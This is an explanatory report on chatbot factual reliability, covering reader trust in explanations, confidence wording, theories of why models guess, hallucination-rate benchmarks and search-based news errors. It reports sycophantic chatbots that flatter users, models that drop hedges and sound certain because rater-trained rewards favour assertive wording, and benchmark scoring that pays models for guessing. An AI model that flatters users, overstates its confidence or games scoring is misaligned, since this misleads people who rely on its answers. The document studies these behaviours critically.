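Longer answers can be slightly less reliable. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that 94.5% of the facts in 100-word biographies written by a model were correct, compared with 90.5% in biographies of about 500 words. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, the longer biography contains between eight and nine times as many errors.

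Other experiments have found that explanations increase people's belief more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with prepared answers from ChatGPT and Perplexity. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers.

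Participants relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. This suggests that people pay some attention to the content of explanations, though only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions.

An explanation doesn't always make people more confident in their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were about equally confident with and without one. Average confidence without an explanation was 5.78 out of 7, which left little room for an increase. Participants were more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low.

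Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning questions. In seven answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could find the error by comparing the two. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones.

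Friedman and colleagues suggest that a medium length may help people think critically. But each question had an answer of only one length, and the seven wrong answers were split among three lengths, so each length had only two or three. One easy question among the medium answers could explain why participants did best with that length. The more informative result is that even the best group missed almost half of the errors, although the reasoning in the wrong answers contradicted the conclusion.

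### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the certainty expressed in an explanation strongly affected readers' estimates of how likely the answer was to be right. Their estimates were highest when the explanation began with "I am sure", lower for "somewhat sure", and lowest for "not sure". If a chatbot matched these phrases to its internal confidence, readers might learn which answers to doubt.

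The researchers simulated this with the ratings they already had. They used a rule that assigned "not sure" to answers with model confidence below a lower threshold, "sure" to those above an upper one, and "somewhat sure" to the rest. For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were 65% and 75%. They then kept only the ratings from people who happened to have seen the wording the rule assigned.

| Model | Readers' AUC, default | Readers' AUC, matched | Readers' ECE, default | Readers' ECE, matched |
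|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.592 | 0.689 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

Both gaps narrowed for all three models. The improvement is somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the thresholds that worked best on these same ratings. When they averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the ECE was 0.203. A little over half of the improvement remains, even though this average includes poorly chosen thresholds.

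The instructions to express doubt sometimes changed the content of an explanation as well as its tone. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When told to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Some readers may have reacted to the physics error rather than to the expression of doubt. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound either more or less certain, and readers' AUC rose by a similar amount.

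Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

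Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to participants' lack of knowledge. Suppose a reader correctly believes that the model's answer has a 40% chance of being right. The other three options share the remaining 60%, so if the reader has no reason to prefer one of them, each has a 20% chance and the model's answer is still the best choice. Knowing that an answer is doubtful only helps someone who can act on it, for example by looking up the answer or leaving the question blank. The participants had to choose an answer using only their own knowledge and the model's response.

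People check answers when they have the means. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which displayed checking tools prominently on the screen, many participants verified a chatbot's medical answers even when it gave no information about its uncertainty. Some participants noticed that the stated certainty didn't always match the quality of the answers, and became less willing to rely on it.

Wording that accurately signals whether an answer is right can help people who are free to reject it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had participants play a trivia game with an imaginary AI called Marvin, which named the capitals of little-known countries. (This is a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who studied difficulty concordance.) Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing if they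 chose to look the answer up instead. When Marvin expressed certainty only about right answers and doubt only about wrong ones, participants made the correct choice 97% of the time.

Another group saw Marvin express certainty about five wrong answers early in the game. These players made the correct choice in 76% of the miscalibrated rounds and still only 86% of the calibrated ones. A third group saw Marvin express doubt about five right answers, and their rate of correct choices recovered to 98% once the wording became accurate. Each group had only 25 people, but the results suggest that false certainty does more lasting harm than false doubt.

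### Why chatbots rarely express doubt

Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of replies from a chatbot called Marvin and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People chose to rely on answers that opened with certainty nearly 90% of the time, and to look up about 90% of those that opened with doubt. They also relied nearly 90% of the time on answers that opened with a plain statement, such as "The answer is", even though these didn't explicitly express certainty.

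The models also answered mostly in plain statements. Zhou and colleagues tested nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models between June and November 2023, and with ordinary prompts only 5% of answers included any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for one, the share rose to 65%. Across all the prompts, certainty was more common than doubt. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 53% were right, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt. The wording was therefore some guide to accuracy, but almost half of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

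Zhou and colleagues trace this to training on the preferences of human raters. Models without this training expressed doubt more often than certainty, while models with it expressed certainty more often. The researchers also examined a reward model, a program that predicts how much raters will like a response. Its scores, which guide the training, averaged 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt.

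The raters' own choices were much less lopsided. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of the texts they preferred, and expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts. Raters may have preferred answers without hedges because the hedged ones were worse on average. But a model trained on such choices can score better by leaving out the hedge, without making the answer any more accurate. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that assertive wording biased how people marked errors, so raters may also have missed mistakes in confident answers.

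Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Once the model has produced an answer, it generates the explanation as a likely continuation of that answer. Text that follows "The answer is A because" usually argues for A, so the explanation can sound certain even if A was only slightly more probable than B.

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that how assertive a model sounded had almost nothing to do with how certain it was. The paper used a program to score how assertive a text was. The scores had a correlation of 0.55 with readers' impressions but only 0.064 with the model's internal certainty.

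*MetaFaith* (2025) compares wording with confidence for each statement in an answer:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|dec(A_n) - conf(A_n)\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of statements, $dec(A_n)$ is how decisively the answer expresses statement $A_n$, and $conf(A_n)$ is the model's internal confidence in it. A score of 1 means that the two match perfectly, and both needless hedging and false certainty lower it. Suppose the answer is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". If the first statement has a decisiveness of 1 and a confidence of 0.98, and the birth year has a decisiveness of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9, the differences are 0.02 and 0.4, so the score is 0.79. Without "possibly", the birth year's decisiveness would be 1 and the score would rise to 0.94.

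*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that brought models' wording much closer to their internal confidence without making their answers less accurate. The method doesn't change the confidence itself, so a model that assigns a 95% probability to a wrong date will still make the date sound certain.

Even perfect wording could help only so much if a model's confidence is an unreliable guide to which of its answers are right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71, about the average in published tests. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding the answers it is least confident in, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. If it attached a warning to those answers instead, readers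 who took the warnings seriously would doubt about half of what it got right.

Readers may also take a hedge to mean a different probability from the one the model assigns. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities to hedging words than people do. If models also use this scale when choosing words, readers will think an answer marked "likely" is less probable than the model's estimate. They would then rely somewhat too little on hedged answers, even from a well-calibrated model.

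### Answers that agree with the user

Some chatbots tend to agree with users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Users may not notice that sycophancy makes answers less reliable. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Their ratings of the two chatbots' reliability and helpfulness did not differ significantly. When the less sycophantic chatbot disagreed with one participant's mistaken theory, the participant kept the theory and rated the chatbot's reliability as low.

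Telling a chatbot to put accuracy first can make users trust it less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a chatbot given this instruction answered 81.9% of questions correctly when challenged, compared with 59.6% for the same system without the instruction. Yet users rated the more accurate version as less trustworthy. The accuracy figures come from a benchmark and the ratings from everyday tasks, so users may never have seen the errors that the instruction prevented.

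### Readers who know the subject

Believing that one knows a subject offers little protection against wrong answers. Among people who judged GPT-3.5's answers, those who rated their own expertise above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues found that when the chatbot was wrong, participants who felt more familiar with the topic were less likely to reach the right answer.

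Real knowledge probably helps. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people in August 2025 to judge 15 short chatbot conversations about common health problems. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice. Tone had little influence, and even tentative replies generally sounded confident to them. This seems to contradict the strong effect of wording in the other experiments.

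The topics may explain part of the difference. Most adults know something about heartburn, and only 11% of participants accepted the inaccurate advice about it, while 36% accepted inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision. People may rely on tone mainly when they don't know enough to judge the advice itself. However, Denecke and Gabarron did not vary accuracy and tone independently, so the study can't separate the effect of tone from other differences between the conversations. They also decided themselves which advice was accurate, without asking a clinician.

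### What may have changed with newer models

No one seems to have directly replicated the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with a current model. There is little research on this question in general. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, included only three studies of how AI systems communicate confidence, with an average of 151 participants. Steyvers and colleagues also did not test long answers to open questions, which are a large part of what people ask chatbots for.

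As with the school mathematics problems, readers whose confidence stayed the same could end up underestimating a much more accurate model.

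## How often chatbots are wrong when answering from memory

Whether readers trust a chatbot too much or too little depends on how often it is wrong, and published figures on this can look very different even when they describe the same answers. In one current test of hard factual questions, the top-scoring model answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly, yet its "hallucination rate" is about 57%. The test is closed-book, and the model may always reply that it doesn't know. Models often give a wrong answer instead, and there is a well-developed theory of why.

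### Why a model guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

The team, most of whom work at OpenAI, traces such answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns patterns from text, but some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model can only guess the date unless the training text contained it.

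To put a number on this, Kalai and colleagues imagine a list of statements, half of them true and half of them random errors. They count the model as judging a statement true if it assigns the statement a probability above a certain threshold. The model's error rate when it writes statements of its own is then tied to its error rate on the list:

$$err \geq 2\,err_{list} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

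Here $err$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $err_{list}$ is the share of the list that it misclassifies. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and wrong responses to a question. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold, and is usually small after the first stage of training. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If $\delta$ is close to zero, a model that misclassifies 10% of the list will therefore be wrong in at least about 19% of its responses about birthdays.

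The formula reflects the fact that a model gives a low probability to each true date it fails to recognise. If the model is calibrated, it still has to produce low-probability dates about as often as they occur in real text, and nearly all the low-probability dates it could produce are false.

The same analysis links errors to rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays after the first stage of training. The link comes from Alan Turing's statistical estimate that when many facts appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. The calculation assumes that the training text has no errors, but real text has errors that models can repeat, so the true rate may be higher.

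In the second stage, developers train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks work against this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score of answering is

$$p - c\,(1-p)$$

On most benchmarks a wrong answer costs nothing, so $c$ is 0 and the expected score is simply $p$. Any chance of being right, even 1 in 365, then beats "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose setting the penalty at $c = t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the confidence that the test demands. Answering is now worthwhile only if

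$$p - \frac{t}{1-t}(1-p) > 0$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > t(1-p)$. The $-pt$ on each side cancels, leaving $p > t$. The table shows the results for a model that is 60% likely to be right.

| Confidence demanded | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at 75% as 2, but their own formula makes it 3.)

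Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular AI benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, "I don't know" might still score lower than a fairly good response containing an error. A developer who wants to top the leaderboards therefore has a reason to build a model that always guesses. Researchers had already put penalties into specialised hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want them in the mainstream benchmarks, with the required confidence stated in the instructions for each question.

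### How much the theory explains

The algebra is correct, but it shows only which behaviour scores best. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both kinds of scoring and compare their errors, so it is unclear how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. Training on human preferences is another likely cause, and Zhou and colleagues linked it to how rarely models express doubt. If raters and reward models score plain statements above hedged ones, new benchmark rules would solve only part of the problem.

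The proposed rule also requires a usable estimate of $p$. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones will do badly under any penalty, because it can't avoid wrong answers without also withholding many right ones. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and less so afterwards. A usable estimate therefore seems to be available early on, though later training may damage it.

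Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats a biography with one false date the same as one with ten, and that a hedged or deliberately vague answer fits none of their three categories. In an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai published with Santosh Vempala in 2024, a "fact" is anything that can occur in the kind of documents used for training, as *Innovation* (2026) explains. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors directly, which is closer to what users mean by an error.

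The lower bound applies only to well-calibrated models that have completed only the first stage of training, so this work doesn't prove that chatbots will always hallucinate, as people sometimes claim. A program with a fixed stock of answers and a calculator, which otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate, though it would be useless for most of what people ask. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the paper, also separates accuracy from hallucination. Accuracy can't reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but a model can abstain from those. Abstaining more often can also lose right answers, so the practical choice is how many of them to give up to avoid a wrong one.

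### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark around this choice. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones. The models being tested have no web search or other tools, and they are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

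The answers are short and exact, so another model can grade them. One question asks for the energy content of a type of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The grader counts "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ now stand for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two main measures are

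$$\text{Net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. Each wrong answer subtracts one point, which is the penalty in Kalai and colleagues' formula for a confidence of 50%. But the instructions don't include the size of the penalty, so a cautious model might hold back answers it was 70% likely to get right, and would score lower on average as a result.

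In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy for current models, corrected some of the others, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, and the company warns against comparing scores across versions.

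### Three error rates for one model

On the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the highest net score belongs to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. Since the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 12% of its answers must be wrong. Out of every 1,000 questions, that makes 790 right answers and 120 wrong ones, plus 90 that are partially correct or missing. The share of wrong answers depends on what one divides by:

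| Out of | Calculation | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 120 / 1,000 | 12% |
| Questions with a right or wrong answer | 120 / 910 | 13% |
| Questions without a correct answer | 120 / 210 | 57% |

The last line is the hallucination rate. Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could be from about 51% to 63%. Of the questions Fable fails to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer to more than half. This does not mean that more than half of all its answers are wrong.

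A model's hallucination rate can rise as the model improves. Suppose Fable learned ten more facts and correctly answered ten questions on which it had abstained. It would still give 120 wrong answers, but now out of 200 questions it didn't answer correctly, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. This also affects the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model avoids a wrong answer. The ten new facts would add 0.10 points for accuracy and subtract 0.14 for hallucination, so the model would score slightly lower despite knowing more and making no additional mistakes.

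The hallucination rate also doesn't distinguish a wild guess from a reasonable mistake. If a model answers 910 of 1,000 questions, each with an 87% chance of being right, and abstains on the other 90, it will get about 120 wrong. Its hallucination rate will then be 57%, even though every answer was worth giving under the benchmark's penalty.

This table shows the problem more clearly by comparing Fable with models from the benchmark's launch in November 2025. The figures for wrong answers and the net scores of the last three models are calculated from accuracy and hallucination rates.

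| Model (November 2025) | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, but when it did answer, it was more likely to be wrong than right. Claude 4.1 Opus had a lower hallucination rate than Fable has now, but it gave well over twice as many wrong answers, even though its question set was easier for most models than the present one. Anyone comparing only the hallucination rates of Opus and Fable would conclude that Anthropic's models had become less reliable.

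At launch, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. A model that refused every question would have had a net score of 0 and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues consider this a limitation of the score and suggest that a later version might subtract only half a point for a wrong answer.

### The cautious model and the knowledgeable one

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of just 4%, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists lower hallucination among the reasons for the model's improved overall standing. Whatever its accuracy, Argon can't be wrong on more than about 4% of all questions. Its accuracy also has a ceiling. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to settings of Claude Fable 5.2, so Argon's can't be above 64. Writing $A$ for its accuracy gives

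$$A - 0.04(1-A) \leq 0.64$$

and therefore $A \leq 0.68/1.04$, or about 65%. That is some 14 percentage points below Fable. If Argon is at this ceiling, it gives 650 right answers and 14 wrong ones per 1,000 questions and doesn't fully answer the other 336. If its accuracy is 50%, it gives 500 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

Whether Argon or Fable is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point, a missing answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $k$ points, Fable scores $790 - 120k$ per 1,000 questions and Argon at its ceiling scores $650 - 14k$. Argon then does better when $k$ is above about 1.3. If Argon's accuracy is 50%, $k$ has to exceed 2.9. Fable would be better for settling an argument about a film, while Argon would probably be better for a nurse who is looking up a dose and can ask a pharmacist if the chatbot has no answer.

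For someone who can easily check answers, such as a programmer who runs the suggested code, accuracy is the most useful measure, since wrong answers do little harm. Someone who accepts whatever the chatbot writes needs to know what share of the answers it gives are wrong. The hallucination rate is most useful to a developer whose product looks something up whenever the model abstains. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model with little knowledge can work well in such a product if it reliably signals when it doesn't have the answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%.

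News reports can easily leave out which questions a hallucination rate covers. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that an unreleased Google model hallucinates 4.2% of the time. The article also says the model answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. The 4.2% therefore applies only to the remaining questions, which are at most 55% of the total, so the model gives wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all the questions. Reading the 4.2% as a share of all the questions makes the model look worse by a couple of points. The same misreading would turn Fable's error rate of 12% into 57%.

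### Subject, difficulty and obscurity

A model's overall score may be a poor guide to its performance in a particular subject. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, but GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 led in health and science. A cheaper model, Grok 4 Fast, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science. Scores near the top were close, so modest differences in what the models had learned could change their order.

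These results can't show whether chatbots are worse at law than at medicine. Artificial Analysis rescales the scores within each domain, so the best model in law and the best in health both appear at the top of the scale. Even with the raw scores, a lower average in law might only mean that the law questions were harder. A lawyer can use the comparison to choose a model, but not to estimate how often that model will be wrong about law.

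The questions are also much harder than what most people ask. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. One example asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The answer is Faulkner County, and the sample wrong answer is Polk County, which is also in Arkansas and sounds just as likely to anyone who hasn't read the decision. A chatbot with a 12% error rate on questions like this could have a far lower one on everyday questions. GPT-4o mini, for instance, did much better on ordinary trivia than on the harder selection that Steyvers and colleagues gave their participants.

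Models tend to do better on questions whose answers appear often in their training text. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday or the title of his dissertation wrong. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong. ChatGPT named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, and was only a year off, so a reader who recognised the university might well have believed the rest.

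Jackson and colleagues found that, among models whose size is public, larger ones generally answered more questions about obscure facts correctly. But the larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, so they may have more facts available without being any better at declining to answer when they lack one.

The questions in the original set were all in English, and many of the sources came from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Someone asking about Indonesian tax law may well see a higher error rate than the benchmark's, especially if little relevant text was available for training.

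### Asking the same question again

A chatbot that chooses tokens partly at random may give a different answer each time it is asked for a date it is uncertain about, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. If a question has only one right answer and two replies conflict, at least one is wrong. Researchers have used such conflicts to detect hallucinations automatically.

Agreement between a chatbot's replies is limited evidence that they are correct. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The correct answer is 1, so even the replies that agreed were wrong. The difficulty comes from the model receiving the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters, not from a lack of knowledge. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and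 counted correctly. Asking DeepSeek-V3 again would probably not have helped, but asking it to spell the word first might have.

Benchmark totals don't show this kind of instability. Jackson and colleagues ran the full test ten times on a sample of models and found that the net scores hardly changed, so they publish results from a single run. That is reasonable for ranking models, but individual answers can still change between runs. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 1,000 of the 6,000 questions right, and always gives the same answers to the rest. Its net score will typically vary by only about half a point between runs, because lucky and unlucky guesses nearly cancel out. Yet about 500 answers will change from right to wrong or from wrong to right between any two runs, and a user who asks one of those 1,000 questions once is as likely to get a wrong answer as a right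 one.

### What a user can infer from one published rate

A published rate applies to one model at one time. The hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Many users would have noticed no change in the product. Settings have a smaller effect. Fable's accuracy on the current test is 79% at its highest setting and 77% two steps lower.

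AA-Omniscience defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The share of wrong answers among all questions can't be higher than this rate, so it is at most 4% for Argon and 57% for Fable. Argon's limit is useful by itself, but Fable's is so high that it is of little use without the model's accuracy.

A user needs a further estimate to apply the test result to their own questions. If a model is wrong on 1% of common questions and 12% of obscure ones, and 90% of a user's questions are common, then out of 1,000 questions the user will get 9 wrong answers to the 900 common ones and 12 to the 100 obscure ones. The overall error rate is 2.1%, far below the benchmark figure, but more than half of the errors come from the 10% of questions that are obscure. The 1% is invented because a benchmark of expert questions doesn't measure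 the error rate on common ones. To decide which answers to check, a user would gain more from noticing which questions are obscure than from knowing the overall error rate more precisely.

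## How often chatbots are wrong when they search or read sources

A chatbot that searches the web doesn't have to remember an obscure fact, but it must find a page that states the fact and then report it correctly. Either step can fail without any sign of it in the answer. In one test, a chatbot had to say in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The question came from a BBC Hindi article that put the share at 7%, but the chatbot answered 10%. It had found an English-language industry website with the more widely repeated figure of 10–12%, according to *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the test from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

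### From the question to the citation

A chatbot answers from sources in five steps. It turns the user's question into a search query. A search engine retrieves matching pages. The chatbot then selects which pages to use, writes an answer from them (synthesis), and adds citations.

The chatbot's search query can leave out the detail that identifies the event, or repeat the user's mistake. The search engine may not have indexed the right page, or the publisher may not let AI companies read it. The BBC, for example, has threatened legal action against companies that copy its content without permission. When the search returns several pages, the chatbot may pick one on the right subject but about a different year or group of people. It may then misread the page or favor what it learned in training over what the page says. The link it adds may also lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim.

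In the sailors example, the error came from retrieving or selecting the wrong source. The answer of 10% was a fair reading of the website, so a user who checked it there would have found it confirmed. Checking a citation can catch a misreading, but it often won't show that the source itself was the wrong one to use.

### A test on the day's news

The question about sailors comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers collected the top articles from six regional BBC services, which publish in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day for each service, with five options per question. The chatbots had web search switched on, and they couldn't rely on memory alone because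 the news was more recent than their training data. The table shows how many of the 2,100 questions each chatbot got right and how many of its answers cited at least one web page.

| Chatbot | Right | Answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
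| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

About 12% of the 12,600 answers were wrong. Many of the errors came from GPT-4o mini, the small 2024 model that Steyvers and colleagues also used. Without it, the error rate is about 8%. On an earlier test of this kind, based on weekly news quizzes, the best systems got roughly 60% right in 2022 and a little over 80% in 2024.

Suzgun and colleagues credit this progress to better models as well as better search, but the chatbots still depend heavily on search. When the researchers switched it off for the English questions, accuracy fell from between 89% and 97% to between 51% and 61%. Grok 4's errors on 25 questions rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day. The scores without search still overstate what the models know, because a random guess among five options is right 20% of the time. A model that knew 46% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%, roughly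 the average without search.

The five options also help a chatbot that can search. If it finds two conflicting figures and only one is on the list, it can pick that one. Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test on the news of 6 April 2026, once with the options and once without. On 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without them, so the share of wrong answers more than doubled. Accuracy fell by 13 points for Grok 4 and 22 points for GPT-4o mini. Three other language models graded the answers given without options, and all three agreed on about 95% of them.

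People rarely give a chatbot a list of possible answers, so the lower figure is the better guide to everyday use, though it comes from a single day. A chatbot would probably do worse with a local paper, because the BBC is easier to find on the web than most news outlets. But the questions were about small details from particular articles, such as the time and place of a car crash in Kanpur. Someone who only wants to know what happened that day may well encounter fewer errors.

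### Finding the wrong page

Suzgun and colleagues then had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows how often each kind of error occurred among all 12,600 answers.

| What went wrong | Errors | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant, or too little | 581 | 38.8% | 4.6% |
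| The answer came from a different source with different details | 490 | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| The answer had the wrong format | 137 | 9.2% | 1.1% |
| The model overrode what it had found | 123 | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| The model misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| The model confused dates or used old information | 27 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
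| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The first two causes make up 71.5% of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that retrieval, rather than reasoning, is the main bottleneck, and that better search would help more than better models. The counts suggest that a chatbot seldom misreads a single fact when it has the right page. But the model itself writes the query and helps select the source, as the researchers acknowledge, so a better model might also search better. The sorting by cause is also rough, since all three models assigned the same cause in 54.5% of cases. In 9.4% they assigned three different causes, and a fixed rule decided between them.

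Some of the answers in the second row are wrong only by the standard of the test. One question asked for the length of the border between India and Bangladesh. The BBC article gave it as 2,500 miles, but the established figure is 4,096 kilometres, or about 2,545 miles, and the two figures matched different answer options. The researchers marked the option that matched the article as correct. A user would hardly call the other answer a hallucination, since the chatbot hadn't made it up. In more serious cases, the chatbot gave a figure for crude oil imports when the question was about all imports. Both figures are real, and nothing in the answer would alert a reader who didn't already know the right one.

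### The same chatbot in Hindi

Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the six BBC services, but only 79.3% for Hindi. Every chatbot was least accurate in Hindi. Excluding GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16% for Hindi and 5% to 8% for the other services.

The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, so readers had no reason to expect more errors than in English. The additional errors seem to come from the sources. When asked questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language news outlet, and an English page about an Indian story often gives different details from the local report.

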